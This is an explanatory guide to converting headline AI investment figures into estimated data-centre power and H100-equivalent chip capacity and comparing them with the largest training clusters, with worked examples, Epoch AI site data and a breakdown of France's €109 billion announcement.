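# How to estimate whether an announced AI investment will pay for frontier-scale compute

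## What an AI investment headline contains

Governments and companies usually announce AI spending as a single total, the headline figure. They rarely state how much computing capacity will result. The total can cover chips, buildings, power plants, research grants, company shares and training courses, and several parties may pay for these over several years. To estimate the computing capacity, an analyst identifies the money that will pay for AI data centres and converts it into electrical power, then into chips. The analyst then compares those chips with the largest clusters that companies use to train leading models, known as the frontier.

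A minister could truthfully use the invented headline "€20 billion for AI, public and private" for any of the four made-up packages in the table below. The conversion from money to computing capacity follows Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a working AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of power for its computers. The largest sites with Nvidia chips hold roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity explained further down) per gigawatt. The last column compares each package with Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which has 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The table treats one euro as one dollar for simplicity.

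| What the €20 billion pays for | Power for computers | Largest site, in H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training cluster on one site | 0.53 GW | 630,000 | 43% |
| Five €4 billion data centres in five cities, for hospitals, ministries and local firms | 0.11 GW each | 126,000 | 9% |
| €12 billion of data-centre buildings and €8 billion for a power plant and grid lines; tenants bring the chips | Room for 1 GW | None | 0% |
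| €7 billion of venture funding, €6 billion of research grants, €4 billion of training courses, €2 billion of office space, €1 billion for a university cluster | 0.03 GW | 32,000 | 2% |

The package of empty buildings provides no computing until someone spends about €26 billion more on servers and networks. An announcement in gigawatts would still make it look like the biggest of the four, because it has room for nearly twice as much computing as the training cluster.

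### From the chip to the campus

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations in AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for computer graphics and which Nvidia now sells in huge numbers for AI. Google has its own design, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) classifies unfamiliar chips by three features: circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, very fast memory, and support for the short number formats common in AI training.

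Accelerators sit in servers, and servers sit in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the load of a rack in a data centre that does no AI work, so AI data centres need liquid cooling.

A cluster is a group of racks connected by a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one job. A data centre campus is a physical site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network connects them. The capacity of a campus is therefore an upper limit on the size of any cluster inside it.

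What the chips will be used for matters as much as where they are. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. A single answer takes little energy, though *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that millions of queries add up to a significant part of AI's energy demand. Training a leading model requires a very large number of chips working together, and spreading them over distant sites adds points of failure. Inference can run on many smaller sites with no link between them. The five city data centres in the table would therefore work well for running chatbots but poorly for training a model to rival the best.

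A promise to buy AI chips is weak evidence that anyone will train a frontier model on them, because most AI chips do something other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers of leading models together had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also examined the research budgets of three AI companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that even there, final training runs took a minority of the computing money and the rest went to experiments and other development work.

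Accountants also divide this money into capital and operating spending. Capital spending pays for long-lasting assets such as land, buildings, cooling plant and servers. Operating spending pays for electricity, staff, maintenance, water and taxes. At an AI data centre, capital spending is much larger than operating spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as it stood in March 2026 with two buildings running, had a capital cost of $7.8 billion and an operating cost of $0.19 billion a year. Headline figures often combine the two. For example, the $15.2 billion that Microsoft announced for the United Arab Emirates contains about $10.1 billion of capital spending on data centres, $3.6 billion of local operating expenses and cost of goods sold, and a $1.5 billion stake in a local company.

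When one company rents chips from another, a total that adds both companies' spending counts the same chips twice. For example, Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them, so the cost of the hardware appears in Oracle's capital spending and again, over time, in OpenAI's payments for computing.

### Measuring power and computing capacity

Power is usually used to relate the money invested to the number of chips, because companies disclose it more often than chip counts and outsiders can estimate it from permits and satellite pictures of cooling equipment. "Power" can mean either IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to servers, storage and network equipment, or facility power, which is IT power plus what the site needs for cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion.

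Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a particular site. In March 2026, Abilene had 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. The PUE that operators publish is normally an average of energy use over a period, and peak PUE is higher because cooling systems have to cope with the hottest afternoon of the year. Google's average across its data centres in 2025 was 1.09. If a developer announces "one gigawatt" and means facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves about 0.71 gigawatts for computers.

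Chips also need a common unit, because a current chip does several times the work of one from a few years ago. One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that became widespread in 2023. That speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second, and another chip's value in H100e is its own peak 8-bit speed divided by that number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives figures that put one GPU of Nvidia's newer GB200 type at 2.53 H100e and one Amazon Trainium2 at about 0.66. An order for 100,000 chips could therefore mean 253,000 H100e or about 66,000, depending on the chip.

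The unit measures theoretical speed and leaves out memory, network quality and how busy the operator keeps the chips. In its data sheets, Nvidia normally quotes a speed "with sparsity", which assumes that the chip can skip part of the arithmetic. This is double the speed that applies to most work, so Epoch halves it. Some companies also count in other units. Microsoft, for example, states its capacity in the UAE in equivalents of the A100, the slower chip that came before the H100.

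### The chain of questions

Six questions lead from the headline figure to a comparison with the frontier.

1. What share is for compute? This is the fraction of the headline that pays for AI data centres. It has to cover the same items as the cost per gigawatt further down the chain. If that cost includes buildings, the share must include the money for buildings.
2. Who pays? The answer splits the compute money among a treasury, a cloud company, a bank and so on. It carries no number of its own into the result, but the next question needs it.
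3. How firm is the money? Some of it may sit in an adopted budget, and some may be a hope that private investors will follow. Nandlall, in *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints*, puts national AI announcements at close to a trillion dollars in all, and regards much of that as intentions and targets with no funding behind them yet.
4. How many gigawatts does it buy? Divide the money by the cost per gigawatt.
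5. How many chips is that? Multiply by the H100-equivalents that a gigawatt supports, for the chips on sale when the buyer places the order.
6. How does the result compare with the frontier when it opens? Divide by the capacity of the largest cluster on that date. If the money goes to several sites, run the sum for each site separately.

As one formula:

```
                   headline figure × compute share × firmness × H100e per gigawatt
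frontier ratio  =  ---------------------------------------------------------------
                         cost per gigawatt × frontier capacity at opening

firmness  =  sum over all payers of
             (payer's share of the compute money × chance that the money arrives)
```

A frontier ratio of 1 means the cluster is as large as the largest in the world on the day it starts work. Suppose that 60% of the €20 billion is for a single AI data centre. The government is due to pay 30% of that part and is 90% likely to deliver. Private companies are due to pay the other 70% and are 40% likely to deliver. Firmness is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The expected compute money is 20 × 0.6 × 0.55 = €6.6 billion, which at $38 billion per gigawatt buys 0.17 gigawatts of IT power, or about 208,000 H100e.

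The ratio is 0.14 against Colossus 2 as it stands now, but the announced site does not exist yet. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion campus would have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. If the announced site opens then, its ratio against Hyperion would be 0.06. Newer chips would raise that to about 0.08 if computing per watt keeps improving by about 34% a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for the leading systems.

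The firmness factor makes the result an average over possible outcomes, which may not match any of them. If the private companies don't contribute, there may be no data centre, and if everyone pays, it will be almost twice the size estimated. It is sensible to repeat the calculation with firmness set to 1 to get an upper limit.

Every step is a multiplication or a division, so an error in any factor carries through fully to the result. Halving the compute share halves the estimate, however accurate the chip specifications are. Confusing units also causes errors. Epoch puts the cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so an analyst who divides by the lower figure and treats the result as IT power will overestimate it by 27%.

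Small errors also compound. If each of the five factors other than the headline figure could be wrong by a factor of 1.25, and all the errors point the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is closer to a factor of 1.65. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a delay in funding both lowers the chance that the money arrives and pushes the opening date back to a time when the frontier is larger.

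Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute has a wide range even though it rests on good data. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity at the end of 2025, 1.9 gigawatts, so Epoch AI did not need to infer capacity from spending. It still had to allow for rounding, the mix of chip generations, and a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power. The result was 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing was close, at 1.64 million, but had a wider range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. An estimate based on an announcement should have a still wider range, because it cannot start from capacity in operation or money already spent, as these two did.

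### Who needs the answer

Forecasters ask whether an announced investment will pay for frontier-scale compute because many of their predictions about AI depend on computing capacity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. In the model, growth in task length is proportional to growth in research computing. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow down after about 2028, moves the date at which agents complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The model assumes that AI can't speed up AI research without more chips, which is contested. Even so, a forecaster who takes announced totals at face value will put too much computing into a model of this kind and get dates that are too early.

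For policy analysts, the estimate matters to questions of national standing and the electricity grid. By Epoch AI's comparison, thirty gigawatts of AI data centres would equal about 5% of average power generation in the United States and about 90% in the United Kingdom, so a British planner has far less room for error. Overestimates can cost money even before construction starts. According to ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), utilities in some regions pay generators a reservation fee based on forecast demand, so projected AI load alone can raise household bills there.

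Investors have the most direct stake. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI notes that it already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. An investor deciding whether to finance a turbine factory or a data-centre developer needs to know how many announced gigawatts will turn into orders, and in which year.

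## What counts as frontier-scale compute

The last step of the estimate divides an announced cluster's capacity by the capacity of the frontier, so the analyst needs a rule for what may go on either side of the division. A cluster provides frontier-scale compute if it meets three conditions:

1. On the date it starts work, it is comparable in size to the largest clusters then training leading models.
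2. Its chips can work together on one training run.
3. One developer controls enough of it to carry out such a run.

Announcements usually give a number for size but not where the chips will be or who will use them. Half a million chips could form one training cluster, or they could be spread across a dozen towns and rented to hundreds of customers.

### The largest sites in late 2026

These are the five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026:

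| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power | Capacity in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

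New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing capacity, because Amazon's own chips do less calculation per watt than recent Nvidia ones. The frontier ratio should therefore be based on computing capacity, which is in the last column.

Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW. That figure described Colossus 2 in mid-June. Winer (2026) explains in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* that the newer, higher figure comes from satellite pictures taken on 28 October. By then Epoch AI counted three buildings as operational, although the August version of its *Colossus 2* had put the completion of the third in February 2027. Two rankings from the same month can therefore differ because one rests on older pictures, so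 an analyst should check the date of the evidence as well as the date of the page.

The order by power is also less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by a factor of only 1.2. Error is less likely to explain Colossus 2's lead over Abilene in computing capacity, which is a factor of 1.45.

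### How fast the record grows

In September 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world was Colossus 1, also in Memphis, with 100,000 H100e. The record reached 200,000 in February 2025, 370,000 in October 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026. Colossus 1's capacity in September 2024 was 7% of Colossus 2's capacity today.

Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the record-holders from August 2024 to May 2026 and found that the record doubled every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. The curve starts at about 93,000 H100e on 11 August 2024, so it can be written as

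```
record(t) = 93,000 H100e × 2^(t / 7)
```

where t is the number of months since that date. For late November 2026, t is about 27.5 and the formula gives 1.41 million. Colossus 2 took the record after the period of the fit, so its 1.475 million is a fair test of the formula, and the two are within 5% of each other.

The fit uses only ten observations, though, and each is an estimate. When Epoch AI repeated the fit 1,000 times with random errors added to the sizes and dates, 90% of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, equivalent to doubling every five to ten months.

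The next table compares the formula's results with the largest site Epoch AI expects on each date. The July 2027 figure assumes that Colossus 2 reaches the 1,776 MW Epoch AI projects for early 2027 and has the same computing capacity per megawatt as now.

| Date | Formula | Largest site expected | Site as a share of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2026 | 1.4 million | Colossus 2, 1.475 million (running) | 105% |
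| July 2027 | 2.9 million | Colossus 2, about 2.1 million | 73% |
| Mid-November 2027 | 4.5 million | QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, 3.5 million | 78% |
| January 2028 | 5.2 million | Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, 3.7 million | 71% |

Epoch AI cautioned alongside its projection that it expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion open. This matters most for a cluster due in mid-2027, when the formula would overstate the frontier by more than a third. The expected return to the trend also looks optimistic, since both later sites are more than 20% below the curve.

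Some of the expected sites are already behind schedule. In June, Epoch AI projected that Abilene would reach 1.0 million H100e on 1 November, which is close to what happened. It also projected that Prometheus would reach 1.0 million in October, but the site had 770,000 in late November. Cedar Rapids was due to have 990,000 by mid-November, but it was not in the top five in late November, so it must have had less than 769,000. It is therefore safer to treat the table's date for the full 3.5 million at Cedar Rapids, mid-November 2027, as the earliest likely date.

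Other forecasts are much higher. On 6 December 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 would roughly double within about 30 days. According to Winer, Musk gave no gigawatt figure and no list of buildings. Doubling would bring the site to about 2.5 GW and 2.9 million H100e in early January, compared with 2.2 million at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that date. *Elon Is Doing It Again*, by the industry analysts Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), says that SpaceX could add about 13 GW in 2027 and identifies sites for more than 9 GW of it. But this forecast counts capacity across many sites, and a company's total could grow several times over without any single site setting a new record.

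For a cluster due to open by early 2028, the list of expected sites is a better guide than the formula, because construction on those sites has begun. The formula then serves as an upper bound. Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that could take the record and judged growth faster than the trend unlikely through 2028, though if Musk is right, that judgement will prove wrong within weeks. For later openings, growth rates are almost the only evidence. A year of growth from Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028 gives 8.5 million at the slow rate of 2.3 times and 12 million at 3.3 times, so no one can know the 2029 frontier to within 20%.

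Delays are expensive under this kind of growth. If the record doubles every seven months, then

```
ratio after delay  =  planned ratio × 2^(−delay in months / 7)
```

and a cluster that opens seven months late has half the frontier ratio its sponsors planned. One that opens a year late has 30% of it. Large delays also happen to the most experienced builders. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the forecast for completing Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was September 2027. A year later Epoch AI had moved it to the second quarter of 2028.

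Epoch AI points out that some companies use "opening" to mean the day a site first draws power, while others mean the day its first cluster comes online. By default, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, it grows by more than 60% in that time. The right date for the frontier ratio is therefore the day the chips can start a training run.

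Most large sites open in phases, and each phase has its own opening date and ratio. Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100e when its first cluster came online in October 2025, which was three-quarters of the record at the time, and it didn't take the lead until the following summer. Epoch AI expected the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates to have 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and 2.0 million in January 2028. The first phase has a ratio of 0.17 when measured against Colossus 2 today, and the January 2028 total has a ratio of 0.54 when measured against Hyperion. Sponsors tend to announce the final size with the date of the first phase, and an analyst who combines the two will calculate a ratio that the site never has.

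### Chips that can work on one training run

Chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. In data parallelism, one common way to spread a run over many chips, the developer makes many copies of the model and gives each a different batch of text. Each copy calculates how its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, should change. The copies then average their changes, and each applies the average before starting the next batch. In the simplest version, no copy can continue until the average arrives, so the slowest link holds up every chip in the run.

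Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the change to each takes two bytes. Each copy of the model then has to send 2 terabytes at each step. This takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, and 1.6 seconds over one that carries 10 terabits a second. Distance adds little delay, since a signal in optical fibre travels 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds. Delay matters much more within a single copy, which is too big for one chip. The chips that share it exchange intermediate results many times within each step, so developers keep them close together.

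A distant site can contribute to a training run if it is big enough to hold whole copies of the model and has a very fast link to the other sites. Chips on one campus may be useless for a joint run if the network between the buildings is poor. Epoch AI notes that an operator might not use a data centre as one training cluster even if all its servers share a network.

Even nearby campuses can be hard to use together for training. SpaceX planned to train its most advanced models across three campuses but ran into delays on the links between Colossus 1 and two other sites more than 10 miles away, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Ludlow (2026) in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*. Light covers 10 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so distance can hardly have been the whole problem, and Ludlow also mentions ageing network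 equipment. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* adds that Colossus 1's mix of several generations of Nvidia chips contributed to the trouble. In a synchronised run, faster chips have to wait for slower ones. SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic instead.

There is still a serious case that a single-site test is too strict, because companies can train one model across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes the two terms in its title, and reserves "distributed" for training across physically distant pools of compute that one central body coordinates. Google has done this for years. The technical notes *multicluster training* describe how it trained an early Gemini model across several sites. Each group of 4,096 chips held one copy of the model, and data parallelism connected the groups, both within and between data centres. The same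 notes quote Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, calling training across data centres "inevitable" at the scale companies are reaching. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel points to more than $10 billion of Microsoft contracts with fibre companies as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI have worked out how to train across sites.

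Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sets out a plan for a 10 GW training run across 23 sites. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with spare capacity, and a 4,800 km fibre network would connect them. Epoch judges the plan technically feasible and rejects the common view that a large run needs one huge site. The plan exists only on paper, but it shows that physics doesn't confine a run to one campus. The reason to use 23 sites is that together they have spare power that no single place has.

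Google's sites are perhaps better evidence against requiring a single site to match the record. Google trains some of the world's leading models, yet it owns none of the five largest sites. The biggest Google site that Epoch AI listed as running in June 2026, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100e, or 21% of what Colossus 2 has now. Either Google joins sites together for its largest runs, or a leading run fits into a site of about that size.

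The reason to keep some form of the test is that companies still pay heavily to put chips in one place. Transformer reads their push for giant sites, despite the difficulty of finding power for them, as a sign that multi-site training loses a good deal of efficiency. Late in 2025, Epoch AI pointed out that a company with one large site also needs planning approval only once. Its best guess was that single-site training would stay the norm for two years, though it was far from sure. In mid-2026, it still described clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale.

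Whether the compute needs to be on one site also depends on the stage of training. Pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data, usually takes place on one site, according to *Built for Purpose?*, a policy brief on European AI data centres (Hess and Sieker, 2025). Reinforcement learning, which comes later and adjusts the model by scoring its attempts at tasks, can need as much computing but is easier to spread over several sites. The more of their budget developers move from pre-training to reinforcement learning, the less it matters whether the compute is on a single site.

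A reasonable compromise is to count several sites as one cluster only if the announcement names a single operator for all of them, dedicated high-capacity links between them and chips of the same type. SpaceX owned all three of its campuses and still failed, so even a plan with these features should be discounted until a training run has succeeded on the combined sites. If any of these features is missing, the frontier ratio should use the largest site alone. It is easy to report the ratio for the combined sites as well, and the gap between the two ratios shows how much depends on the network.

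Volunteers who pool their machines over the internet would need three days to send the 2 terabytes in the example above, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Some methods send far less data, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds such training technically feasible at frontier scale and growing about 20-fold a year. But it also concludes that these projects are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. An estimate should not credit a government scheme with the combined compute of university machines it promises to link over ordinary connections.

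### Anchor customers and many small clients

A large, well-connected data centre may never be used to train a leading model if no single customer has enough of its capacity. Hess and Sieker describe two ways to fill a large AI cluster. In the anchor-customer model, one or a few developers commit to most or all of the capacity, often before the building is finished. In the multi-client model, the operator rents to many companies, start-ups and universities that each need a low or moderate amount of compute.

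Both arrangements solve the same problem for the owner, who has spent billions on hardware that loses value every month and can't let it stand idle. One contract with an anchor customer removes most of that risk, but there are few such customers. By the brief's count, 36 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations (roughly the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023) by October 2025, and 25 of them came from five developers. According to the brief, leading AI developers are the only customers with workloads this heavy, and Europe has one, the French company Mistral.

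The tables in *Built for Purpose?* show who uses each cluster. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business build for themselves, so they are their own anchor customers. Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, and Oracle's chips at Abilene serve OpenAI. Other sites rent to many tenants, such as the one in Mäntsälä, Finland, where the cloud company Nebius has about 60,000 H100e. Hess and Sieker think this multi-client approach suits Europe better, but they accept that training frontier models would probably no longer be the purpose of sites run this way.

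For the frontier ratio, what counts is the largest share that one developer can use at one time:

```
usable capacity  =  capacity of the cluster × largest developer's share
```

If the biggest tenant at a site with 500,000 H100e holds 10% of the capacity, that tenant has 50,000 H100e. The operator could in theory give one customer the whole site for three months, but the other tenants have contracts too.

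This condition also applies to Colossus 2, the world's largest site. It has at least four users, and how they divide it is not public. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter Measured AI, Anthropic rents about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX, and Google has contracted for about 110,000 more. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 GPUs. If those GPUs are part of the 325,000, Anthropic has roughly 105,000 at Colossus 2, which would be 18% of the site at 2.53 H100e each. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and the start-up Reflection have unknown amounts of its capacity.

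The largest capacity that a single developer controls on one site may therefore be lower than 1.475 million H100e. The largest site in the table with a single user is Abilene, where OpenAI has 1.019 million. An analyst who applies the third condition to an announced cluster should also apply it to the frontier. Dividing by Abilene's capacity instead of Colossus 2's raises every ratio by 45%. It is sensible to give both ratios, since SpaceX might still keep more than a million H100e of Colossus 2 for its own models.

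### How much of a site a training run needs

The share needed depends on the size of a leading training run, about which developers disclose little. GPT-4 probably trained on about 25,000 of the older A100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, xAI's leading model in mid-2025, trained on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips. The largest site in the world had the equivalent of 300,000 at the time, so the run would have needed about a third of its capacity.

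Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month in December 2025. Colossus 2 has about four times the capacity Atlanta had then, so it could complete more than 90 a month. These figures are a poor guide to how much compute a developer needs to compete now, because nobody at the frontier is training another GPT-4. But they do explain why a developer can train a leading model at a site it shares with others or uses mostly for experiments.

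No comparable figure is public for the leading runs of 2026. Epoch AI projects that the largest run will use 500,000 H100e in late 2026 and 2.5 million in late 2027, starting from Grok 4 and assuming that training compute grows fivefold each year. The 2026 figure is 34% of Colossus 2's capacity, close to the share of 2025's largest site that Grok 4 would have needed. The 2027 figure is 71% of the 3.5 million H100e expected at Cedar Rapids.

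A training run that grows fivefold a year will outgrow a site that grows 3.3-fold a year. Developers could respond by training for longer on the same chips, and Epoch AI notes that its figure of 2.5 million may be too high for this reason. They could also join sites together, which is the main reason to expect the second condition to loosen.

For a cluster that opens now, a reasonable minimum is a third of the largest site's compute, all available to one developer. For one that opens in late 2027, the minimum should be higher, perhaps half, or about 70% if Epoch AI's projection is right. These thresholds are based on one well-documented run and an extrapolation, so a ratio of 0.3 is borderline, though 0.05 is clearly too low. The single data centre in the worked €20 billion example has 0.14 times the compute of Colossus 2, which is too little even if it opens now and one developer uses all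 of it.

### Three hard cases

#### A large site used only for inference

Colossus 1 held the world record in late 2024 and early 2025. It now has 276,000 H100e and 340 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Anthropic uses it for inference because its mix of chips made it a poor place to train Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. It now fails the first condition because it is only 19% the size of Colossus 2. It fails the second for a run that uses every chip at once. It meets the third because one developer has all of it.

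An inference site with uniform chips and a fast network throughout would count as frontier-scale capacity, because its owner could switch it to training within a short time. Capacity depends on the hardware and the contract rather than on current use, which can change. For an announced site, the question is whether the design includes a network that joins all the chips. If the sponsors have left it out to save money, the site will stay an inference site.

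Inference sites still help their owner train models by freeing chips elsewhere. If a developer moves its chatbot traffic to a new site, it can use more of its main cluster for training. This is a reason to include the site in an estimate of the developer's total compute, but not to give the announcement itself a frontier ratio.

#### Ten sites of 100 MW

Ten such sites have a combined 1 GW, enough for about 1.2 million H100e, which gives a ratio of 0.81 against Colossus 2. Each site alone has 120,000 H100e and a ratio of 0.08. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the sites are counted together or separately, and the list of owners is usually enough to decide this. If each site has a different operator and is in a different city, they count as ten small data centres.

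From a public list of AI data centres, Winer adds up 1,074 MW across the European Union's 27 member states by the end of 2026, which is 86% of the power of Colossus 2. The sites have different owners and customers, and the largest, Nebius's site in Béthune in northern France, has 120 MW. A headline about "a gigawatt of European AI compute" would be accurate, but the largest cluster that anyone could train on would be about a tenth of the size of Colossus 2.

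Ten sites of this size, run by one operator and connected by new fibre, would be more promising. But because smaller sites hold fewer copies of the model, the ten would still be less promising than the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical design, which average more than 400 MW each.

#### A cluster that is at the frontier when announced and not when it opens

In October 2025, *Built for Purpose?* listed a campus that the cloud company Fluidstack planned to build for Mistral at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 500,000 H100e in 2026. The largest site in the world that month had 370,000. On paper, France was about to have the world's largest AI cluster, with an anchor customer already in place, and the second and third conditions looked good.

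If the campus had opened on time at full size, in late November 2026, its ratio against Colossus 2 would have been 0.34, just enough for a leading training run by the threshold above. But the list Winer used has no EU site above 120 MW for the end of 2026, and 500,000 H100e would need about 400 MW. If the same 500,000 H100e arrive in January 2028, their ratio against Hyperion will be 0.14.

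## Separating compute infrastructure from other AI spending

To find the compute share of a headline figure, an analyst works out what each sum in the announcement will buy. A sum counts as compute only if the cost per gigawatt also includes what it buys.

Epoch AI's model of a typical one-gigawatt site in the United States gives a good idea of what that cost covers. The main capital costs are servers, the networks that join them, construction with liquid cooling, substations and fibre cables to the outside world. The model assumes that the grid supplies all the electricity, so it includes no power plant. AI spending then falls into five classes:

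| Class | What it covers | Does it count towards compute? |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers and networks | Racks of accelerators and the network that joins them | Yes |
| AI buildings and cooling | Buildings designed for AI racks, with their cooling, substations and grid connection | Yes, if someone is also paying for the servers |
| Dedicated power | Power plants and batteries built to supply the site | No, but note it separately |
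| General cloud and colocation | Data centres for ordinary computing, or space for any tenant | No, unless the sponsor states the AI chips or AI power |
| Everything else | Research, talent, adoption, venture funding, operating costs | No |

Colocation means renting out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. If the sponsor gives one sum for several classes of spending without a breakdown, the analyst should record the compute portion as a range from zero to the full amount.

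Money for buildings counts only alongside money for servers because neither is any use alone. Of the $38 billion per gigawatt, servers and networks take about $26 billion and the building with its equipment about $12 billion. With money in billions of dollars and capacity in gigawatts of IT power:

```
space             =  existing space + building money / 12
working capacity  =  the smaller of (server money / 26) and space
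```

By this rule, $10 billion buys 0.38 GW of servers for existing buildings, 0.26 GW at a complete new site, or no computing if it all goes on buildings. An investment can therefore add a lot of computing without any construction. According to Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit*, a summary of a *Guardian* investigation, the cloud company CoreWeave and the British government announced a £1 billion investment in 2024 that was supposed to bring two new data centres, but nobody built them. That matters a good deal for construction jobs, but a compute estimate depends on whether the chips arrived in any data centre.

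### The French list, project by project

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment, French and foreign. In his speech, published on the government website Vie publique, he described the investment as data centres and partnerships. *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a brochure from Business France, the state agency that promotes investment in France, contains the official list of projects. Twelve of the list's 14 entries give an amount. The table uses the highest amount in each entry and splits Brookfield's entry in two.

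| Investor | € billion | What the money is for | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-Emirati consortium led by MGX | 50 | A 1 GW campus for AI | AI servers and buildings |
| Fluidstack | 10 | Initial sum for a 1 GW AI supercomputer | AI servers and buildings |
| Evroc | 4 | A 96 MW data centre for up to 50,000 GPUs | AI servers and buildings |
| Sesterce | 0.4 | A data centre for training and inference | AI servers and buildings |
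| Brookfield, through Data4 | 15 | Data centres in several regions | AI buildings |
| Prologis | 3.5 | A 400 MW project in the Paris region | AI buildings |
| Telehouse | 0.4 | Space for up to 25,000 GPUs | AI buildings |
| Apollo | 5 | Loans for energy projects | Power |
| Amazon | 6 | Cloud infrastructure up to 2031 | General cloud |
| Digital Realty | 6 | Data centres in Paris and Marseille since 2020 | General colocation |
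| Equinix | 1.4 | Data centres in Paris and Bordeaux | General colocation |
| Brookfield, other | 5 | Possibly data transfer, "chip storage" and energy | Mixed |
| Iliad | 3 | Data centres, GPUs, a research laboratory, chatbot subscriptions | Mixed |
| **Total** | **109.7** | | |

Business France does not show how the government reached "more than €109 billion", but the upper amounts in its list add up to €109.7 billion, so the headline figure is probably their sum. That would include the full €50 billion for the MGX campus, which the list gives as "up to" that amount, and Amazon's entire €6 billion plan, although Amazon announced €1.2 billion of it in May 2024.

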